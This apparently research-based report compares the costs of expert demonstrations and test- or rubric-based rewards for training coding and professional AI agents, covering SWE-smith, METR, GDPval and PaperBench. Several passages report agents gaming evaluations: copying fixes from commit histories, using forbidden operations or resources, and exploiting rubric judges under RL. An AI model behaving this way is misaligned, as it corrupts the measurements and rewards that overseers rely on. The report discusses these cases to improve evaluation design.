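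Installing projects by hand limits how many tasks this method can produce, so *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gave the job to a language model. The model drafts up to three installation recipes from a project's setup files and revises them using the error logs. It produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The researchers started with about 450,000 pull requests and kept 153,400 after simple filters, such as requiring each pull request to change tests as well as code and to change no more than 15 files. After installation and testing, they had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, or about one for every 21 of the original pull requests.

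In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work by installing the current version of each project once and then introducing hundreds of bugs. One method asks a language model to rewrite a function from its description, which often introduces a mistake. Another deletes a loop or swaps an operator automatically, and a third undoes an old pull request. They kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail and the tests then finished within two minutes. A language model wrote the issue text.

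A set of 50,137 tasks built from 128 projects cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time, or about 2.7 cents and 1.5 seconds of labour per task. The price includes issue texts for only 10,000 of the bugs, and writing the rest would have cost about $1,000 more.

The number of tasks somewhat overstates the method's usefulness, because the most common kind of bug, an error deliberately introduced into a function by a language model, was also the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model separately on about 500 solved tasks of each kind and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 5.7% after training on deliberate errors, compared with 8.6% to 9.2% after training on automatic edits, rewritten functions or undone pull requests.

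In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built 8,135 tasks from commits in project histories, without needing human-written issues. They generated tests for commits that lacked them and had a language model write the issues from the failing tests. Models trained on these issues did almost as well on SWE-bench Verified as models trained on human-written ones, solving 27.8% of tasks compared with 28.0%.

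Studies disagree on how well artificial bugs compare with real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which SWE-smith's tasks gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym's, even though there were many more of them, and concludes that real data is better. Yang and colleagues had found SWE-smith about eight percentage points ahead when they trained on 500 trajectories. They used different agent software and partly different teacher models from SWE-Gym's builders, which may explain the disagreement.

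The pipelines of 2026 are much larger. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes filtering 33.3 million pull requests to about a million. It reports 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, but elsewhere gives the number of working environments as 717,122. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes 45,320 environments that AI agents built on a cluster of 64 machines. Its developers then removed trivial tasks and those where the pull request didn't match the issue, which left about 10,000. Liang and colleagues save resources by sharing one installation among commits from the same quarter of a year. At this scale, computing accounts for most of the cost and human labour for a small part.

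There is still plenty of material for new tasks. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) estimates that GitHub holds about 300 million public pull requests. At SWE-Universe's yield of about 2.4%, those would produce about 7 million tasks. The yield could be lower, though, because the projects that builders have passed over may well be harder to install or have fewer tests.

### The same tasks for imitation and for reinforcement

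These environments seem well suited to RL, and Badertdinov and colleagues describe theirs as particularly suitable for it. But Pan, Jain and Yang and their colleagues all used theirs mainly for imitation. They ran a strong commercial model on the tasks, used the tests to discard its failed attempts, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the successful ones. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning, a form of distillation with the usual myopic objective, and it uses the tests only to select which attempts the smaller model copies.

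All three groups trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which solved about 7% of SWE-bench Verified beforehand.

| Dataset | Tasks | Teacher | Attempts copied | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 (4,578 available for training) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 (8,686 attempted) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 40.2% |

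None of these groups was short of tasks. Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 trajectories because they ran out of money for computing, and Yang and colleagues tried only 17% of their tasks. Yang's team made 17,906 attempts with Claude, of which 36% succeeded, and capped each attempt at $2, so the bill was at most about $36,000. Pan and colleagues put the usual cost of an attempt with a frontier model at $1 or more. At $1 per attempt, Yang's team would have spent 13 times as much on demonstrations as on the tasks, even though no person recorded the demonstrations.

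With the same agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% of the tasks, 18 points more than the student model trained to copy it. But the student was still improving as Yang and colleagues added trajectories. Jain and colleagues saw diminishing returns. Their 14-billion-parameter model levelled off at around 800 trajectories, while the 32-billion-parameter one continued to improve.

Later models trained by imitation scored much higher. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that distillation raised a Qwen3 model from 22.0% to 64.0%. *daVinci-Env* reports 62.4% and 66.0% for two sizes of model after SFT, with no sign of levelling off as the data grew. Part of the rise may come from better base models and teachers. Still, the results fit the view that the cost of demonstrations is the limit, since the shortfall should then shrink as the data grow, at least until the model reaches its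 teacher's level.

Pan and colleagues also tried to improve their model without further demonstrations from stronger models. Their fine-tuned model attempted each task six times, and they added its 868 successes to the 491 trajectories from the stronger models. With this combined training set, the score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With agent software that guided the model through fixed stages, two rounds of training on its own successes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 7% to 10%, but the 32-billion-parameter model's score only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

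This is a weak test of outcome rewards, because the method learns only from successes and favours easy tasks, which supply most of them. Pan and colleagues suggested that a stronger base model or a better RL algorithm might work. The test still shows why a research group with a small budget would choose imitation in 2024, when a few hundred trajectories from someone else's model tripled the score.

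Another early project, SWE-RL, used RL without running any code. According to Yang and colleagues, it rewarded a model for writing a patch whose text resembled the real one. This avoids the work of installing software, but a correct fix that is written differently scores badly, so the reward shares some of imitation's narrowness. The model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but Jain and colleagues list this as the result of choosing the best of 500 attempts.

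Model developers have since used test-based tasks in RL. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, built from real issues for RL. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which AI agents find the relevant tests and write the commands to run them. Its developers included any repository with more than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and at least two accepted pull requests. They then used SWE-smith's method to get more tasks from their environments.

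### What programmers don't leave in the repository

Code repositories contain very little material for training a model to copy how human programmers work. The Django repository contains the two finished lines, but it doesn't record which files the programmer opened, what they searched for, or which fixes they tried and abandoned. Pan and colleagues point out that SWE-bench's training set also contains finished patches without the step-by-step actions that led to them.

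A model can still learn to predict the patch from the issue, but this skips the reasoning that leads to the patch, which an agent needs most. How much that reasoning matters is hard to measure without human recordings. Jain and colleagues came closest by training one student model on a teacher model's written thoughts and actions, and another on the actions alone. The student trained with the thoughts solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.4% for the other. Human thoughts might help more or less than the teacher model's did.

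Kim (2026) argues in *The Conversations Beneath the Code* that the most useful information is never recorded in a computer file. In one example, an engineer has to configure a program on a new group of servers, whose size the team changed the previous Tuesday. If the engineer was at the meeting about the change, they tell the AI agent and the job succeeds. Otherwise the agent relies on outdated documentation and fails, possibly without anyone noticing.

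Kim proposes recording senior engineers' screens, editors and terminals while they work. Within half an hour of finishing, the engineer would watch the recording and explain what they were thinking. A four-hour session would cost around $1,000. Kim also proposes setting up fictional companies where real engineers, designers and managers would work together for weeks, with everything recorded. The paper reports no experiments, and Kim leaves open whether such recordings would improve a model enough to justify the price.

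Researchers have collected some real sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories whose developers agreed to public logging. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, partly from the same source and partly from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. In these sessions, people give instructions to coding agents, so the agents do most of the searching and editing. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) is closer to a set of human demonstrations. For that study, researchers wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code that recorded what volunteers did. They paired each recording with one that a language model had made up, to compare the two as training data.

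None of these collections has a published price, so the only figure for what a recorded session might cost is Kim's estimate, which works out at $250 an hour. If an engineer took half an hour to fix a typical SWE-smith bug, a human demonstration would cost about $125, and 5,016 of them about $630,000. Yang and colleagues paid at most $36,000 for the same number of demonstrations from Claude, and that total includes the cost of failed attempts. The half-hour is a guess, but an engineer would have to average under two minutes per bug to match that price.

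For software repair, researchers had free tests and cheap model attempts, but almost no human attempts. They gave up on human demonstrations without trying many, so their choice is weak evidence of how good an agent trained on such demonstrations would be.

### When the tests are wrong

Programmers write tests to check their own fix, and a test that does this well can be a poor judge of somebody else's. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

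- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the issue didn't mention. One fix to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, introduced a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name. A correct solution that calls the function something else fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics package, fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
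- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because nobody audited the rest. All 82 had passed an earlier review meant to remove such faults. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all.

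OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later also audited that benchmark's 731 public tasks, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, labeling 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

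The reviewers found overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, counting only ambiguous issues and narrow tests.

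The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. They passed some because the tests were weak, and probably others because they remembered the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model noted in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. Models can also look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

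These are benchmarks, and the fault rate of the laboratories' private training sets could be higher or lower. A training set can also tolerate some faults, since a developer can drop any task that the model never solves. The audits show how much skilled work it takes to find out whether a set of tests is fair. Having five engineers review every task in SWE-rebench would take more than 100,000 reviews. Badertdinov and colleagues instead trained a model to judge tasks, using the expert reviews from SWE-bench Verified. It correctly predicted whether the tests were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

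Model-written tests are not yet a full substitute either. Jain and colleagues ran their trained agent 26 times on each SWE-bench Verified problem, and it solved 64.4% of the problems at least once. They then tried to pick out the correct attempts without the benchmark's own tests. Model-written tests often couldn't distinguish good patches from bad ones, and a second model that read the attempts was biased by their style. Each method alone levelled off at 42% to 43%. Together they reached 51%, 13 points below what perfect grading would have achieved.

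The damage from a bad test depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose a model makes 16 correct attempts at the Pylint task, but only one passes because it happens to use the function name the test requires, get_annotation. Under the formula that DeepSeek used, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 gets −0.26, so RL would make the model less likely to repeat 15 correct solutions. A developer who uses the tests to select demonstrations would discard those 15 and train on the one that passed, which wastes money but doesn't train the model to avoid correct solutions.

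Weak tests harm both methods because they let wrong answers count as successes. Kim cites an earlier audit, SWE-bench+, which found that 31% of passing patches had passed because of weak tests, and that another 33% were for issues whose text leaked the solution. Removing such cases cut the measured success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. This problem is also worse for RL, because it keeps generating attempts and reinforces any that pass.

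### Buying private repositories

Data vendors have also begun paying large sums for companies' private GitHub repositories, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. These repositories contain both the bugs and the engineers' fixes. The vendor or its customer restores the code to its state before a fix and checks whether a model can repair it, as with a public project.

Millions of public pull requests remain unused, so buyers of private repositories are probably looking for quality. A model is less likely to have seen a company's private code in pretraining, so it is less likely to pass by remembering the fix. Commercial software may also be closer to the work that customers want agents to do. But private repositories, like public ones, don't include the engineers' searches and failed attempts, and their tests can be just as narrow.

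The purchase is a fixed cost that a vendor can spread over every task in the repository and every laboratory that buys them. According to ChinaTalk, selling a finished environment to another customer costs the vendor almost nothing, and vendors hurry to do so because environments lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk also reports seeing data showing that Mercor, one of the largest vendors, had sold software engineering environments to the Chinese company Alibaba. Barber and Denain report that prices of $200 to $2,000 per task are common across the industry, and that rare, especially complex software tasks reach $20,000. SWE-smith's tasks cost less than three cents each to generate, so buyers who pay the higher prices are presumably paying for difficulty, realism and tests that somebody has checked.

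## Research and professional tasks that take experts hours or days

Software repair tasks are cheap to build because programmers leave tests in their repositories. Lawyers, bankers and scientists rarely leave anything as easy to turn into a grader, and one piece of their work can take a day or longer. To train an agent in these fields, a developer has to pay for the work itself or for a way to grade it.

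Evaluations are useful evidence of what this costs, because their builders publish how much expert time they used. The builders also had to recruit the kind of people a training project would need and get usable work from them. Evaluations are not training sets, though, and METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, keeps most of its tasks private so that models don't train on them.

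### What METR got for 2,529 hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, so it pays people to attempt the tasks it gives to agents. Its HCAST collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), and covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its RE-Bench collection has seven machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each.

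*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used all of RE-Bench and 97 of the HCAST tasks, which range from one minute to 30 hours. The people who attempted them averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, so the recordings are similar to the demonstrations a developer would buy for imitation learning.

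In METR's study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. (An appendix puts the number of attempts at about 460, which would make the success rate 62%.) All the human attempts in the study took 2,529 hours, including a negligible amount of time spent on 249 attempts at tasks lasting a few seconds. METR therefore paid for about 8.8 hours of work per success on the longer tasks.

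The earlier formula for the cost of N demonstrations, N(hw + q), assumed that every attempt succeeds. If only a share s of them do, the developer pays for 1/s attempts on average to get one that is worth copying, and the bill becomes

N(hw/s + q)

This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Longer tasks raise the cost because h goes up and s tends to go down. On METR's longer tasks, s was often below 0.5.

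METR's pay scheme caused some of these failures. METR's job advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, lists a base rate of $100 an hour. Anyone who completes a task also gets $50 for each hour that people take on average, and the fastest gets another $100 per hour. On an eight-hour task, the fastest person to succeed would earn $2,000, while someone who worked just as long and failed would earn $800. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme encouraged contractors who were stuck to guess or give up, and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more. A developer buying demonstrations could pay differently, but some people failed because they didn't know enough about the subject, and better incentives wouldn't have helped them.

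The cost also depends on how well the demonstrator knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The cheapest demonstrator is therefore someone who already works on the code, but an AI developer usually can't hire such a person for every project it wants to cover.

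By January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in its original collection. It had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR can use estimates because it only needs to know how long a task would take, whereas a developer training an agent by imitation needs somebody to do the task.

METR doesn't explain why it measured so few, but cost is a likely reason. Kwa and colleagues say they mostly avoided tasks in which a single mistake ruins the attempt, partly to keep down the cost of human attempts.

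### A day of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's evaluation of models on professional work from 44 occupations. Each of its 1,320 tasks consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work an expert produced in response. The experts had at least four years of experience and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

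The average task takes 8.6 hours, but half take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605. The experts estimated these times themselves, and other people in their occupation checked the estimates. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours in one place and 6.7 in another. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, so the checking cost q is not trivial either.

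OpenAI values the average task at $391. It multiplied the hours each task takes by the median wage in that occupation, which works out at about $45 an hour. It acknowledges that experts this experienced would cost more.

Like a code repository, a GDPval task includes the finished work but not the steps that produced it, so a developer who wanted demonstrations would have to record the experts as they work.

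GDPval also suggests which recordings would be worth buying. In blind comparisons, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, as good as or better than the human version 47.6% of the time. Meta had stopped buying written answers when its model reached a similar level. But the models in GDPval did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. Demonstrations would therefore probably teach them most on the longest tasks, where each demonstration costs the most.

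### What experts charge in 2026

Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, said in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that it pays experts an average of $105 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives a later figure of $111, taken from the company's website. At that rate, the average GDPval task would cost about $960, two and a half times the value OpenAI assigned to it.

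Advertised rates vary widely by field. The table adds figures from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

| Expertise | Advertised pay per hour | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry | Up to $350 | CBS News |
| Dermatology | Up to $250 | Mint |
| Medicine in general | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
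| Finance | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physics | Up to $170 | PYMNTS |
| Law in general | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Checking AI search results, no specialism | $50 | CBS News |

Most people who train AI earn much less. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites a survey by the payroll company Deel in which 6% of AI trainers made more than $100 an hour and 30% made between $15 and $20.

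Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, w is not constant, and the thousandth demonstration could cost more than the first. Graders would also cost more, since they take expert time too, so the comparison depends on how many expert hours each method needs.

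Buyers also have to make sure that an expert did the work. According to Mint, Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because the company has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. If a contractor secretly used a chatbot to produce demonstrations, the developer would be paying a specialist's wage for training data generated by a model.

### Results that a program can measure

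In one RE-Bench task, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run faster without changing its behaviour. The score is the logarithm of the time the new script needs for 1,000 training examples, so cutting the time from 100 seconds to 50 counts as much as cutting it from 50 to 25. Other RE-Bench tasks score a model's prediction error or the share of programming problems it solves.

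An expert needs a working day for such a task, but a computer can grade each attempt by running it and measuring how long it takes. These times nearly always differ between attempts, so the training algorithm can learn even from a group of attempts that would all fail a pass-or-fail test.

A timer doesn't check that the script still behaves as it did, so someone also has to write tests for that. In another RE-Bench task, the agent must build a text-prediction model without certain operations. According to Kwa and colleagues, models sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could catch. This made little difference to the researchers' measurements, but it would matter more in training, because RL would reward the trick whenever it raised the score.

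In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original collection and changed the definitions of 40, about a third in all. METR says these tasks generally had confusing instructions, were easy to reward-hack, or had errors in their scoring. Specialists had built this collection and used it to test agents, so a vendor producing thousands of tasks in a hurry should expect at least as high a share of faulty tasks.

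Automatic scores can also miss much of what makes work good. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by an algorithm, and that most jobs have standards of success that no algorithm can score.

### Rubrics for replicating research

A rubric can cover more of those standards. The most detailed public example is PaperBench, an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent reads a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results, writing all the code itself. Its rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025).

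Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper, and the branches divide it into experiments and then into smaller requirements. The builders kept dividing until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. A criterion might require that the code for an experiment looks correct, that the code actually ran, or that its results match the paper's. The judge gives each criterion 0 or 1. The score of any branch is then the weighted average of the scores below it:

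S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a paper has two experiments and the rubric gives the main one twice the weight of the other. An agent that meets half of the main experiment's criteria by weight, and none of the other experiment's, scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 3, or 33%. Partial credit matters because no agent came close to reproducing a whole paper. The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%.

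Each rubric took several weeks from a first reading of the paper to final approval, and one of the paper's authors helped write it. Starace and colleagues estimated that each rubric took several full days of an expert's time, and they found it hard to train others to write rubrics well enough.

Each attempt also costs money to grade. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI used a language model. It cost about $66 per attempt, and its grades matched those of human graders on 83% of criteria. A judge based on OpenAI's o1 cost $830 per attempt and matched them on 84%. With the models of early 2025, spending more than twelve times as much raised agreement by one percentage point, so developers can't always get a more reliable grader by paying more.

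Demonstrations of this work are also expensive, and they are incomplete. OpenAI hired eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three of them attempted each paper, and only the best attempt continued after the first week. On a set of three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. A model trained on those attempts would be copying work that met less than half of the rubrics' requirements. Developers who wanted complete demonstrations would have to pay for many more hours or find people who already knew the papers well.

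### What happens when a model trains on a rubric

OpenAI used PaperBench's rubrics to test models that had not trained on them, so the judge's 83% agreement was measured on attempts that weren't optimised to fool it. Random mistakes largely cancel out over 416 criteria, but RL trains the model to exploit systematic ones. If the judge tends to accept a certain style of code, attempts written in that style will get higher rewards, and the model will use it more.

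PaperBench hides the rubric from the agent to stop it from working towards the criteria instead of the task. This would work less well in training, where thousands of graded attempts would gradually reveal what the judge rewards. Criteria that only require the code to look correct would be the easiest to exploit. Criteria that require matching results are safer because OpenAI reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine, which lets the judge distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. Even without such training, agents used forbidden resources, a category that includes the original researchers' code, in 10 of 646 runs. Starace and colleagues recommended that later work test judges with submissions designed to deceive them.

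A rubric should be harder to game than the general helpfulness reward that caused trouble for DeepSeek, because it is more specific, but a model still judges whether each criterion has been met.

Commercial rubric training works similarly. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold reports for CNN that Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade a model's answers, and that the model is trained to get better grades. In one project, comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, wrote jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier. Foody told CNN that this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny, and that the solution was to hire experts on the humour of different places. Mercor would profit from that solution, but it does suggest that the first rubrics had not captured a standard most people share.

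### When experts disagree

The GDPval experts also often disagreed. Two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of the ratings.

A developer can reduce this noise by paying more experts to judge the same work. Suppose one piece of work really is better, there are no ties, and experts make mistakes independently. If two experts agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. But an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, so three would need almost five and a half hours, compared with 6.7 hours to do the task in the same analysis. A reliable human judgement of one attempt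 therefore takes nearly as much expert time as a demonstration, and RL needs dozens of judgements per task.

The value of research is even harder to assess. PaperBench could rely on the original authors because they already knew what their experiments had shown. Nobody has that knowledge about a new research idea, and its value may not be clear for years. Ought had this situation in mind when it argued that outcome data for long tasks can be almost impossible to gather.

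Imitation still requires some judgement of research, because someone has to decide which researchers are worth copying. But a developer can rely on track records, hiring people whose past work has held up and recording what they do next without waiting to find out whether the new project succeeds. The resulting agent might copy the habits of good researchers and miss what made their ideas good, which the developer would find hard to detect without a way of judging research.

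### One eight-hour task, both ways

One of the HCAST tasks involves a program that works out how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. The programmer has to make it run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, without changing what it does. This takes a skilled person about eight hours. The following calculation is an illustration and does not use METR's actual costs for the task. It rests on these assumptions:

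- Engineers earn $120 an hour, the highest rate in PYMNTS's report for software engineers.
- Half of the human attempts succeed, and failed attempts also take eight hours.
- A second engineer spends two hours checking each successful demonstration.
- Both methods need the original program and the instructions, so the calculation leaves these out.
- Before using the task for rewards, the developer pays for one successful human attempt to prove that it is possible. METR made sure of this for its own tasks.
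- Writing and testing a program that measures the speed and compares the outputs takes 16 hours. A rubric takes 24 hours, which is at the low end for PaperBench.
- An attempt by the model costs $28.80, or 3% of eight hours' pay. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives roughly this percentage for tasks that current models complete half the time.
- One training run makes 64 attempts. Checking them by program costs nothing, a model judge costs $66 per attempt, as in PaperBench, and an expert judge takes 109 minutes, which costs $218.

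A usable demonstration then costs 8 × $120 / 0.5 + 2 × $120 = $2,160. The table shows the cost of rewards with three kinds of grader.

| Cost item | Program | Rubric and model judge | Expert judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the grader | $1,920 | $2,880 | None |
| One successful human attempt | $1,920 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| 64 attempts by the model | $1,843 | $1,843 | $1,843 |
| Grading the attempts | None | $4,224 | $13,952 |
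| Total for the first run | $5,683 | $10,867 | $17,715 |
| Each further run | $1,843 | $6,067 | $15,795 |

Even with the cheapest grader, the first run costs as much as 2.6 demonstrations, mostly for labour, because someone has to build the grader and someone still has to do the task. After that, another 64 attempts cost less than one more demonstration if a program grades them, as much as 2.8 demonstrations if they are graded with the rubric, and more than seven if expert judges grade them.

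Developers pay for a human attempt at the task whether they use expert demonstrations or reward design. Recording that attempt gives them a demonstration for the model's initial training at little extra cost, so for long tasks it makes sense to buy both kinds of training data together.

The totals depend heavily on the assumed costs of grading and of running the model. PaperBench's judge reads whole repositories of code and checks hundreds of criteria, which is more than most eight-hour tasks would need. An experimental version by Starace and colleagues cost about a tenth as much. If grading cost $6.60 per attempt, a further run with the rubric would cost $2,266, about the same as one demonstration. The estimate by Erdil and colleagues implies a cost of only $7.50 for each attempt by the model, which would lower all the totals by about $1,360.

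The comparison also depends on the expert's wage. At the $400 an hour advertised for civil rights attorneys, an eight-hour demonstration would cost $7,200 under the same assumptions. If the model's costs stayed the same, a further run with the $66 judge would then be cheaper than one more demonstration, although the rubric and the first human attempt would cost $16,000. Rewards therefore save the most money when experts are expensive and the developer can reuse a grader many times. If experts must judge every attempt, a higher wage also makes rewards more expensive.

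### What laboratories buy from experts

Laboratories could afford many of these demonstrations. Yang and colleagues trained their software agent on 5,016 trajectories. At $2,160 each, that many eight-hour human demonstrations would cost about $10.8 million. Mercor says it pays its experts more than $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS, so this is less than three days of its payments. At the same price, 600,000 demonstrations, the number of reasoning examples that DeepSeek used, would cost about $1.3 billion, or nearly a year of Mercor's payments. Whether cost rules out imitation for day-long work therefore depends on how many demonstrations an agent needs. The figure of 5,016 is only a rough guide, since it comes from training a small model on short software repairs.

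*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Project Mercury, in which OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then tests on financial statements and modelling. Each banker was expected to submit one model a week, and had to correct it after a review before OpenAI used it. If 100 people did this for a year, they would produce about 5,000 models. If each model took ten hours, which is a guess, OpenAI would pay them about $7.5 million.

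OpenAI could use these models as demonstrations or as reference answers for a grader. El Chmouri doesn't say which, or whether anyone recorded the bankers' steps.

In another Mercor project, the same people produced both kinds of data. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a former journalist who joined several hundred other contractors on the project. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor cancelled the project within days of Katya joining.

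According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such criteria because most work has no objective test of quality. The client in Katya's project paid for a rubric even though it already had an expert's answer to copy, which is what the capability explanation predicts for fields where graders are expensive. But the client may have found that an extra hour or two on a rubric improved its model more than the same time spent on another answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how the contractors' hours were divided and how well the model did when trained on the answers alone.

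## Demonstrations made cheap: model output, video and workplace recordings

An eight-hour expert demonstration costs about $2,000. Developers can get demonstrations for much less from a stronger model, from tutorial videos already online, or from recordings of employees doing their usual work. If developers moved away from imitation because of its cost, these cheaper sources should lead them to use it again for most of training, not just to get a model started.

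### One day of recordings, extended by a stronger model

In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) trained PC Agent-E, an agent that operates Windows by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Two people spent a day recording short tasks on their own computers and produced 312 usable trajectories, each taking about three minutes. At $20 an hour, each trajectory would cost about a dollar.

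Checking the recordings took almost no work. Annotators whose actions no longer matched the instruction could discard the recording or rewrite the instruction to fit what they had done, and simple rules removed the remaining errors. The writer of an RL task can't fix mismatches this way, because the grader has to score whatever the model does. One task in the researchers' test benchmark was to clear the YouTube history, and the original grader gave full marks to agents that deleted the entire browsing history.

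The recordings showed what the annotators did but not why, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong commercial model of early 2025, write a plausible thought for each action. For each step, they then gave Claude the screenshot and the human's earlier actions, and sampled nine alternative next actions with reasons. Nobody tested whether these alternatives would have worked. This produced about 27,000 training examples, nine-tenths of them from Claude, each with the human's earlier actions as its history.

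The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, on these examples. Training took about 160 chip-hours, or $320 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The researchers also trained the same model on other data and tested every version on 141 tasks in Windows programs.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 full attempts by Claude | 26.2% |
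| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 full attempts by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories with Claude's alternatives at every step | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, for comparison | 32.6% |

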